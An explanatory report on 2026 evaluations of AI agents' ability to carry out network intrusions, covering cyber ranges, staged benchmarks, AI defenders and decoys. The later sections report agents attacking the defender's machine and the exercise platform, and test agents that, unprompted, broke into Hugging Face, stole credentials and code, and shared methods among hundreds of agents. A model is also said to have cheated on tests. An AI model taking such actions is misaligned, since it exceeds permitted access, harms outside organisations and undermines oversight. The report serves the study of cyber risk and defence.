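According to Thesis9, an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. Even a 78% success rate would be far above anything AISI had seen on The Last Ones in April, when the network was weaker and contained a planted route.

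The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much, but several headlines used the figure for the fastest run. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the test. Thesis9 points out that the time taken to build a test doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed to pass it.

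The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed on the earlier ranges. The costs in the table come to roughly $10 per hour of running time, compared with $59 for the best agent on the university network in 2025. The comparison is loose because the two networks were very different, and the Zero Energy figures cover only model usage, not the people who prepared the test. Still, the price of computing would not deter a criminal who expected to earn thousands of dollars from a victim.

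Both Astra models always succeed on Zero Energy, so they differ there only in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor for about 40% of the price. Zero Energy can still be used to measure whether a future model is faster, but not whether it is more likely to get in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin.

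GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. According to Thesis9, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol averaged 94% on single network attack challenges, against 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Astra always solved Zero Energy and Sol never did. Small gaps in reliability could explain some of this difference, because they add up over a long attack, but Zero Energy probably also demanded something that the single challenges didn't.

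### Research during the attack

AISI's account of how the models worked suggests that Zero Energy was harder because it required original research. Earlier agents mostly tried known techniques until one worked. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that both Astra models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research" on Zero Energy. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. They also built their own tools and repaired ones that didn't work. Zorz reports that the work drew on knowledge of operating systems, network protocols and cryptography.

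A year earlier, ARTEMIS needed hints to find some of the flaws it could exploit on the university network. The Astra models had no hints, and AISI did not tell them where to look. Their success is therefore better evidence of open-ended reconnaissance inside a network than any earlier test provided.

AISI had not seen agents do original research on its own ranges before, but those ranges had planted routes, so an agent that found the route had little reason to do research. Some of the change may therefore come from the new test as well as the new models. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and did not get through, which suggests that the models account for much of the change.

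### An unintended head start

AISI intended the models to start outside the company's protected systems and break in, but a mistake in the set-up gave them more access to the internal systems than planned. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will separately test starting from outside the network and starting from a foothold.

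Zero Energy therefore doesn't show whether these models can break into a well-protected company from the internet. The mistake also affects the evidence on lateral movement. According to Zorz, the models could reach internal systems without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines, whereas an ordinary attacker would have had to take one over and work inwards from it.

Specialists spent months securing this network and the NCSC helped review its design, but the mistake still got through. Real companies often make errors like this, and few have their networks reviewed so carefully. A model that can exploit an unplanned error is a threat to these companies, even if the test provided little evidence about the harder case of a correctly configured network.

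### Who was watching

In April AISI said that it wanted future ranges to include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system read the alerts, investigated strange behaviour or cut the intruder off.

That is a large gap, because a typical successful run lasted 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days with GPT-6 Astra. An agent that experiments on protected services for that long may produce a lot of unusual activity, and a good security team would have had many chances to notice it. The solve rate doesn't show how many of the 23 successful runs such a team would have stopped. The automated tools didn't stop any of them. Many smaller companies have no one watching for alerts at night, so the test is more realistic for them than for a bank.

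### Safeguards and access to the models

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and warns that the results don't reflect how they perform with the safeguards on. According to Constantin, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help. Thesis9 adds that OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security users and monitors how they use it.

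Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what an agent can automate, because filters would hide its abilities. But such tests are a poor guide to what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do in December 2026, which depends on how well the safeguards work and when someone releases a comparable model without them. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated in October, one would reach GPT-6.2 Astra's level around the middle of 2027.

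### How closely the network resembles a real one

Zorz lists further differences between Zero Energy and a real company, some of which made the attack easier. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The machines also lacked the updates released since September 2026, so flaws that software makers had fixed by the November tests may have remained open, though many real companies are further behind on updates.

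The other differences are harder to judge. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. A larger network takes longer to explore, and cloud services would require other skills. But employees who might open a malicious attachment and old servers that nobody updates would give an attacker more ways in. According to Thesis9, the small size gave the attacker fewer ways in but also less to get through. AISI notes that a network without cloud services is unusual today, so the result may not carry over to most companies.

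According to Zorz, AISI also says that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve on these results, which it describes as a lower bound on the models' abilities. That holds for networks like Zero Energy, but the models might do worse on a network with a cloud system, full Windows protections and a security team, since those would make some parts of the attack harder.

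### Stages that the ranges tested

Zero Energy gives strong evidence on reconnaissance inside a network, because the models had to work out by themselves which systems mattered and where they were weak. It also gives strong evidence on exploitation, at least of services an intruder can already reach. Its evidence on lateral movement is weaker because of the unintended head start. The Last Ones adds evidence on lateral movement, since the agent must move across several parts of the network, but its machines were badly protected and AISI had planted the route.

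A run counted as solved as soon as the agent had administrative control, so the models did not have to keep their access or take data out. They also did not have to choose a target, research it from the outside or get in from the internet. At Pellworth, an agent with that control could probably open the contracts database, but it would still have to find the right files and send them out without being removed from the network.

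All the successful runs were unattended, but AISI had already chosen the target, connected the agent and decided what would count as success. In a real campaign, an operator would have to do these things.

### Disagreement about "hardened" targets

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber ability when it launched the model, and Constantin reports that AISI's results support that rating for both Astra models. A model meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy fits the second criterion, because the models had only an objective and had to work out their own way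 to reach it. It provides little evidence on the first, because the network was a simulation of a single company.

Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and that attackers using it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

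The two findings are compatible if networks can be hardened to different degrees. Zero Energy was much better protected than The Last Ones and followed many standard defensive practices, but some of its Windows protections were off, its updates were at least two months old, and its set-up contained a mistake. Its defences were therefore well above those of many ordinary companies but below those of a fully hardened target. AISI's result is more relevant than Irregular's to a company that has done most of what security advisers recommend but still has a gap somewhere. After AISI's result, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Irregular's result suggests that closing the remaining gaps still made a difference against GPT-6 Astra.

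## Tests that score each stage separately

AISI's ranges show how often an agent took over a network and how many steps it completed, but not which kind of step stopped it. Two 2026 tests, one by a Chinese university and one by an American consulting firm, score parts of an attack separately. A third, by Irregular, shows how far success rates fall when an agent has to join the parts.

The earlier *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combined five categories of cyber tests, including simulated networks, in one framework. Its makers warn that they can't yet guarantee that benchmark scores carry over to professional security work. They also had an interest in the results because they were testing a model of their own, and the models they compared are now more than a year old.

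### Breaking in and spreading

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part test built at Fudan University. The first part covers breaking in and contains 15 real web applications, such as blog and online shop software, with 110 flaws between them. Of these flaws, 56 were already public, 18 were real but unpublished, and the researchers planted the other 36.

The second part mostly tests what the agent can do after it gains a foothold. It has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 lie on a route through the network and 113 are decoys. The agent gets the address of an entry point and tries to take control of as many machines as it can. It has to take over the entry machine first, so the score also partly measures its ability to break in.

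Six models attempted each web application and network three times without hints. They were limited to two hours and to 150 actions on each web application or 500 on each network. The table gives the share of web flaws each model exploited and the share of network tasks it completed, where completing a task means proving control of a machine.

| Model | Web flaws, average | Web flaws, any of 3 tries | Network tasks, average | Network tasks, any of 3 tries |
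|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 26% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12% | 21% | 13% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 12 of its network runs, and its figures leave those out.

The two columns count different things, so they don't show that breaking in is twice as hard as spreading for GPT-5.5. The web score is the share of all the flaws that the model exploited, but an attacker may need only one. GPT-5.5 exploited 31 flaws at least once, across 12 of the 15 applications. Its break-in rate is therefore higher than its 28% web score, but lower than 12 of 15, because not every flaw gives an intruder control of a machine.

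GPT-5.5 completed 44% of the network tasks at least once in three tries. If it had the same 32% chance on every task, it would have completed about 68%. The 32% average therefore combines tasks that the model often completes with tasks that it rarely or never completes, and an attacker gains little by retrying the second kind.

Liu and colleagues also ran the tests with hints, which helps to separate reconnaissance from exploitation. When they told GPT-5.5 which pages had flaws, and of what type, its success rate on web flaws doubled to 33%. They attribute most web failures to poor exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. Yet it still failed on two-thirds of the flaws when it knew where to look, so exploitation must be a large part of the problem too. On the networks, a map alone barely helped several of the models.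 With both a map and a list of specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5's score rose from 32% to 46%.

Agents failed on the networks in two ways. They spent many of their actions on machines with no useful weakness, where an experienced tester would have moved on, and they failed to use the access they had already gained. In one case, an agent took over a company's internal wiki, which contained login details for the code store where the next useful flaw lay. None of the agents searched the wiki thoroughly, so none got any further. PentestGPT-V2, a specialist scaffold for penetration testing, failed on the same cases for the same reason.

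Results also varied a lot between networks and between runs. The best agents took over nearly everything in some ranges and never got past the entry point in others. Liu and colleagues conclude that these systems "are not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

That conclusion applies to models from the first half of 2026 working for two hours at most. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over Zero Energy in every run, though each takeover took more than five hours. Web applications remained difficult for later models. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) covers 100 private web targets, each with four steps that an agent must complete in order and without hints. On 25 November, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 targets solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 12. These figures aren't comparable with AgentCyberRange's, because BB Arena gives credit only when an agent completes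 all four steps.

### Booz Allen's seven stages

The Cyber Weapon Index divides an attack more finely. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced it in September with results for 18 American and Chinese models. Booz Allen is a consulting firm that sells cyber services, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that the firm released the index together with a product for disrupting AI attackers. Alarming results help sell such a product, so the index's results call for more caution than AISI's.

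The models attacked a network that ran on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. They started either with a stolen employee login or with none. Each model controlled an attacking machine directly, without a scaffold. Booz Allen scored the models from the network's logs, not from the models' own reports. The table shows the furthest stage each model reached and counts all earlier stages as passed.

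| Stage | Models that got this far | Models that got no further |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 17 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-Super, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3.6-35B |
| Foothold | 11 | Nemotron-Ultra |
| Credential access (obtaining logins) | 10 | Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5-397B |
| Privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions) | 8 | None |
| Lateral movement | 8 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5-Cyber, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
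| Control of the network | 4 | Claude Mythos, Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1, GLM-5.2 |

The remaining stage, reconnaissance, comes before all of these. Only Qwen3-Coder failed to get in.

Most of the models that failed to take over the network stopped at one of two stages. Six got in but didn't establish a stable presence, and four moved between machines but never controlled the whole network. Four others gained control, but only Claude Mythos did so reliably, succeeding in every attempt that began with a stolen login. Booz Allen reports that it was also the only model to succeed from outside the network without a login.

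A model's furthest stage can make it look better than it is, because the model may have reached that stage in only one lucky run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached lateral movement and DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped at initial access, but both scored 34 on the part of the index that measures progress through the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 on the same measure without getting past credential access.

Booz Allen then gave a scaffold to Claude Sonnet 5, which had come fifteenth, and reports that it rivalled Mythos. GPT-5 also scored far higher with a better scaffold in the ARTEMIS trial on the university network. The ranking therefore tests models without the scaffolds that a capable attacker would always use. Booz Allen didn't test open-weight models with scaffolds, so its results may greatly understate what Chinese models can do.

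Booz Allen added newer models to the index within days of the first edition. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, reads the new charts as showing two models with full marks, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, and three that occasionally finish. By 28 October the index covered 30 models, and Booz Allen (2026) put three of them at the top level. Claude Opus 5 took control of the network in every attempt, with and without a stolen login. The open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash raised the best Chinese score for carrying out an attack from 47 to 70. The best American score was 86, the same as Mythos scored in the first edition. If a model that takes control of the network every time scores no higher than 86, that is probably close to the maximum, and the test can no longer separate the strongest attackers.

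Sanabria, a security commentator, criticizes Booz Allen for giving no costs, and he assumes that nobody was trying to stop the attacks. The firm calls the network defended, but it describes the intrusion sensors in its method as a way to check scores. Sanabria accepts the choice of a Microsoft network because most companies that attackers hit use one.

### How errors build up along a chain

Irregular tests single skills and whole operations side by side, which shows how much an agent's success rate drops between the two. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, each scenario is a real incident rebuilt as a new network that the model can't have seen in training. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. The first three rows of the table are average success rates on single tasks, and the last row is for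 whole scenarios.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Progress on whole scenarios has been fast. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, completed none of the scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 at least once, and GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10. The percentages are approximate, since Sol's scores on single tasks differed by four to six points between tests. In the earlier test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol scored 98%, 91% and 56% on the three kinds of single task and 28% on scenarios.

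Multiplying success rates explains part of the drop. An agent with an 85% chance at each step would finish eight independent steps 27% of the time, which happens to be Sol's rate. But the same calculation doesn't work for Astra, which scored 100% on two of the three kinds of single task and finished only 59% of scenarios. Evasion doesn't seem to explain the shortfall, since Astra evaded detection no better than Sol but finished scenarios more than twice as often. Steps inside a scenario may be harder than the single tasks. Irregular attributes the drop to models failing to join the steps together, for example by choosing the wrong branch, losing track of earlier findings or failing to repair a problem they caused.

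With errors of this kind, failures at different steps aren't independent. Suppose an agent inside Pellworth Medical's network wrongly notes that a stolen password opens the contracts database. It can then carry out the next five steps perfectly and still fail, because all of them depend on the note. If it notices the mistake and goes back, it can still succeed. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can therefore give an estimate that is too high for an agent that doesn't check its notes, or too low for one that does. Irregular acknowledges that its measurement of how errors accumulate is still coarse.

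Open-weight models seem to be following the same path a little later. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 was strongest on single tasks. By October its successor, GLM-5.3, was succeeding at multistage attacks, although it broke its instructions in separate tests, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

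A harder scenario should count for more than an easy one, so Irregular has also published a way of rating scenarios. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* rates the difficulty of the test for a person, not the performance of a model. Its authors give every step a score, usually between 0 and 10, based on five skills: finding flaws, exploiting them, reconnaissance, staying hidden and deceiving people. They rate a sixth skill, planning and coordination, once for the whole operation. The total is:

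total = planning ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps, and the last term ensures that a step with a score of zero adds nothing. Because difficulty rises roughly exponentially with each extra point, the hardest step largely sets the total, but a long chain of steps still raises it. Ten steps that each score 3 total about 5.3 before planning is counted.

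Irregular applied the formula to a ten-step exercise that imitates APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step was lateral movement, at 3.4, followed by collecting and exfiltrating data, at 3.0. Each step's score is in the range Irregular considers suitable for a newcomer, but the whole operation scored 5.4, which calls for an experienced researcher. A model could therefore pass a separate test of each stage and still be unable to run the whole operation.

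### Where the tests agree and where they don't

AgentCyberRange and the Cyber Weapon Index both found that most models struggled to turn a first success into control of a network. The best agent in AgentCyberRange completed under a third of the network tasks in an average run. In the Cyber Weapon Index, only 4 of the 17 models that broke into Booz Allen's test network ever gained control of it. Irregular named coordinating an operation as one of GPT-5.6 Sol's clear weaknesses. The agreement is more convincing because the three tests used very different targets. For example, AgentCyberRange has no attacks on Windows domains, the kind of network Booz Allen used.

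The two tests gave different results for breaking in. Nearly every model got into Booz Allen's network, but no model exploited more than 28% of AgentCyberRange's web flaws, even with three tries. Most of the difference comes from test design, because Booz Allen measured whether a model got in at all and AgentCyberRange measured how many flaws it could exploit. Counted by application, GPT-5.5's score on AgentCyberRange was 12 out of 15, which looks much closer to Booz Allen's result.

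Test results also differ on whether a better scaffold gets agents through the later stages. A better scaffold did so for Claude Sonnet 5 in Booz Allen's test, but the PentestGPT-V2 scaffold failed in AgentCyberRange. Liu and colleagues tried PentestGPT-V2 only on cases that every other agent had already failed, so its failure shows that scaffolds have limits, but not that they are useless. How much a scaffold helps probably depends on whether the model can already do each step.

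This pattern may no longer hold for the strongest models of autumn 2026. Three of them reached the top level of the Cyber Weapon Index, so the index no longer shows a stage where they reliably stall. GPT-6 Astra still failed about four in ten attempts at Irregular's scenarios, which suggests that long and varied operations remain harder than taking over one test network.

### Persistence and exfiltration

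None of these tests gives a useful score for persistence. One of AgentCyberRange's eight networks requires it, because some machines restart during the test and the agent needs a way back in. But Liu and colleagues don't score persistence separately, and a run lasts two hours at most. Booz Allen includes persistence in its definition of a foothold, which 11 of the 18 models reached, but leaves the foothold out of its chart of where models stall. Neither test shows whether an agent could keep its access for weeks.

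AgentCyberRange's tasks and Booz Allen's stages don't include exfiltration, and both treat control of machines as the goal. The APT29 exercise includes exfiltration, but Irregular used that exercise to rate difficulty, not to test an agent. Sending data out unnoticed depends on evading detection, the only skill at which GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

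## Tests in which the network is defended

On an undefended range, an agent that retries a failed step uses more tokens but faces no other consequence. At Pellworth Medical, a run of failed logins might lead a security analyst to disconnect the job-applications server, change the passwords and fix the vulnerability the agent used to get in. The attacker would then lose the foothold and everything that depended on it.

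Persistence is also hard to measure without a defender. If nobody is looking for the intruder, keeping access takes little more than surviving a restart, whereas a defender who tries to remove the intruder may or may not succeed.

AISI said in April that it "cannot say for sure" whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. RAND's researchers called for tests with active defenders for much the same reason. A few groups have now run such tests, most of them security companies with a commercial interest.

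### An AI attacker against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tests the same attacker on the same networks, with and without AI defenders. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, and the rest for the firm that supplied the larger exercises. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold, and it was given an entry point and a goal. The defenders could read logs, block connections, change passwords and isolate machines. They also had network maps and administrators' logins, as a company's staff would.

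The first tests used two small simulated networks and lasted an hour each. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Defence | 6-machine network | 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A single guarded machine made little difference because the attacker used similar machines nearby. The two stronger defences stopped the attacker completely, and a single agent in charge of everything cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session. But on the larger network the defenders won by blocking traffic so broadly that nobody could reach any of the servers. At Pellworth that would also have stopped customers from placing orders. The score counts only captured flags, so it doesn't reflect this disruption.

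The larger exercises were professional training scenarios, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers.

| Network | Defender | Length | Defender first noticed attacker | Machines taken over |
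|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | – | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | After about 2 h | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | After about 20 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | None | About 48 h over several sessions | – | 16, including some outside the planned 15 |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | After 32 min | 0 of 15 |
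| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | Never | 0 of 15 |

The defenders detected the attacker in three of the four defended runs but contained it in only one. In that run, Opus 4.6 shut the attacker out 16 minutes after detecting it, and the attacker tried unsuccessfully for the next six hours to get back in.

At the technology company, the Opus defender tripled the time the attack took, but the attacker still gained control of the company's accounts. The defender had changed passwords across the network but missed the ones on its own monitoring tools, which gave the attacker a way in. The smaller model detected the attacker about six times as fast (ten times, according to the paper's abstract), but changed no passwords and locked itself out of the network in the fourth hour.

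The attacker took no machines in the defended runs on the healthcare and government network, but this may overstate the defender's effect. In the alias2-mini run, strong passwords and limits on repeated logins kept the attacker out, not the defender. The attacker also had far longer to work in the undefended run. It held only three machines after its first session of about four hours, compared with none over a similar period when the network was defended.

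Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in their summary that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. That range leaves out the alias2-mini run, in which a defended network fell as completely as an undefended one, and weaker defences such as the single guard that let the attacker take four of six flags. They ran each defended exercise only once with each defender, so luck may explain some of the differences.

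The attacker was also very easy to notice, setting off 4,157 alerts in its first 32 minutes on the healthcare and government network although it had been told to be stealthy. The researchers think their results probably overstate how well defenders would detect a real attacker. The attacker was also weak by current standards, since Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones.

The defender's presence changed what the attacker did. When the attacker couldn't reach its targets, it attacked the defender's machine and the platform that hosted the exercise, until the researchers put both off limits. In an early run, the two agents shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which included passwords.

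### Commercial monitoring, and AISI's own cloud

Security software can respond to attacks automatically. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested an autonomous attack tool made by their employer, the security firm Horizon3, against an eight-machine network protected by Microsoft's endpoint software. In early trials, alerts from previous runs built up until the software rated the machines as high-risk. It then suspended accounts, isolated machines and stopped the tool's attempts to steal logins and move between machines, and several runs in a row produced almost nothing.

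The researchers cleared the alerts before each run. This makes runs comparable, but it also removes any record of earlier attempts. A real company's software would keep that record, so a failed attack may make the next one easier to detect.

When software leaves a person to decide whether to act on an alert, a noisy attacker can still go unnoticed. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly two to 13 a day, came from real attacks.

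AISI's two-week test of its own cloud systems more closely resembled the conditions in a working organisation. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how several leading models searched for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which held no real data but had the same defences and monitoring as the live one. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model, using less than £150 in tokens, found a five-step route to other users' work. AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed this route.

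The platform had two monitoring systems. A basic commercial one flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. The more advanced one flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI does not report what percentage of the activity either system caught.

This test doesn't show that an agent could steal data from AISI unnoticed. The agent had the owner's permission, and AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams were running the exercise, so they would record an alert rather than remove the agent. A real intruder would first have to get a researcher's access, then finish all five steps and take the data before anyone acted on an alert.

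Because the tests were authorised, the models also had expert help. When they reviewed source code, they overstated the severity of many flaws, and AISI's most experienced engineers had to work out which ones mattered. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that teams in a parallel exercise kept a human expert involved in anything important. An attacker without that help can try each suspected flaw, but on a monitored network every attempt may raise an alert.

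### How much of an agent's activity defenders detect

No published test gives a general detection rate, and the closest figures measure different things. Irregular's evasion tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded about half the time, come nearest to a repeatable score. Liu and colleagues found that agents in AgentCyberRange could get past defences on individual machines but left warning signals when under defensive pressure. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) reports that its agents left traces of the kinds that standard monitoring tools look for, but that further work is needed to measure which of those traces would raise a reliable alert.

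AI models are also imperfect at detecting attacks. The research arm of the security company Simbian gave 11 models realistic activity logs and asked them to find the attacks, according to Security Today (2026). None passed, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each ATT&CK tactic.

### Decoys

Decoys are fake files, logins or systems that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any contact with one is a strong sign of an intruder. A Horizon3 study found that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, according to Chee (2026, *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*). The study covered 10,962 decisions by models and 47 human professionals, according to the company's paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). The models chose targets from snapshots of systems and did not attack a live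 network, so the study measures their judgement about what to attack but not what happens afterwards.

*Making attacking agents pay* (2026), by Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested seven models in 773 live attacks on a controlled Amazon cloud account. Each agent started with limited access and had two hours to reach protected data, run code or gain wider permissions. The account already had ordinary decoys, but they only raised alarms and nobody responded, so 70 of 71 runs reached at least one objective. Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap designed to mislead an agent or waste its time. With all nine in place, 13 of 70 runs succeeded.

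Four weaker models succeeded in 39 of 40 runs without the traps and in none with them, while OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of ten. The traps lengthened Astra's average run from nine minutes to 81 and raised the average model cost from $5.55 to $21.77.

The extra time matters because the agents otherwise worked quickly. After five minutes, 41 of 71 runs without traps had reached an objective, compared with none of the 70 runs with traps. The quickest detection in the larger Dynamic Cyber Ranges exercises took about 20 minutes. The two environments are very different, but an agent that finishes in five minutes does not need to be stealthy unless the defence responds automatically.

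Booz Allen reports that decoys linked to automatic responses cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own two-hour trials. All three companies sell security products or services, and none of these results comes from an independent evaluator.

### Intruders who are already inside

The published evidence on persistence is mostly about defenders. Both of the larger exercises in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* included leftovers from a simulated earlier break-in, such as malicious programs and secret accounts. The AI defenders removed them in two of the four runs. In the other two, an earlier intruder's way back in could have survived, even though the defenders had administrator access to every machine.

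This is some evidence of how hard a clean-up is, but it doesn't show whether an AI agent can keep its own access. The longest defended run lasted about 12 hours. In that run, the attacker obtained an administrator's new password after the defender changed it, which is one of the skills persistence requires. But the defender never removed the attacker, so the run didn't test whether the agent could return after losing access. Testing that would take weeks and a defender who keeps looking for the attacker.

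### Whether agents will stay noisy

One reading of these results is that agents' noisiness is temporary. Developers and testers have mostly put agents on ranges where noise carries no penalty, so agents have had little reason to learn to avoid it. Tracebit has already found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects its published methods to end up in future models' training data. GPT-6 Astra finished more than half of its attempts at Irregular's scenarios, some of which are monitored. On this view, the gap in agents' performance between defended and undefended networks will close, as other gaps have.

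The other reading is that defenders will improve too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders draw on the same models, so each advance helps both. They cite an earlier study that found no significant difference between the two sides in competitions where AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. Defenders also know their own network, and once they plant a trap, every later attacker has to deal with it.

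There is too little evidence to say how well AI agents can automate intrusions into defended networks. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on evasion in Irregular's tests, although it was better at finding and exploiting flaws. This is a reason to doubt that stealth improves automatically with other skills, but the comparison covers only two models from one developer. Most of the other evidence comes from single runs with an attacker model from early 2026 and from trials by companies that sell the defence they tested.

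The results suggest that a defence that notices an attacker and acts within minutes can greatly reduce what today's agents achieve, while one that only records alerts may change very little. No evaluator appears to have published results from repeated attacks by the strongest autumn 2026 models on a network with a staffed security team.

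## Real systems that agents broke into during safety tests

The closest thing to a test against networks with real staff happened by accident. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and AISI reported or confirmed that agents under test had acted against outside organisations. The agents could do so because the limits around the exercises failed or, at AISI, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. People set the agents' tasks, but nobody directed the attacks that followed.

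### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and tried to get them. Nobody had told them to target the company. Testers always supply the target on cyber ranges, so this is rare evidence of agents choosing whom to attack.

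On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' logins exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of the next day, agents had used exposed logins and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on one of its production machines. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also set up a way to keep sending instructions to the machines they controlled. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, collected a large number of internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The campaign covered all five stages, including exfiltration, which the ranges leave out.

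The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent about two and a half days inside its network, and the company counted about 17,600 actions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. Most of those actions led nowhere, Fortune (2026) reports, but the agents could keep retrying on this live network, as they can on an undefended range.

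*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700, although early reports described only one. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigated the agents' behaviour together with METR. The agents shared what they found, so when one devised a way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. RAND's researchers had seen one model benefit from another's progress on the same target, but the sharing in this attack was on a much larger scale. This makes the incident a poor guide to what one agent can do alone.

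The activity also came mostly from one unusually persistent model, which OpenAI had built for internal research and never meant to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it. One Sol agent repeated a break-in that another agent had already worked out, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get further. This is consistent with Sol never having solved Zero Energy.

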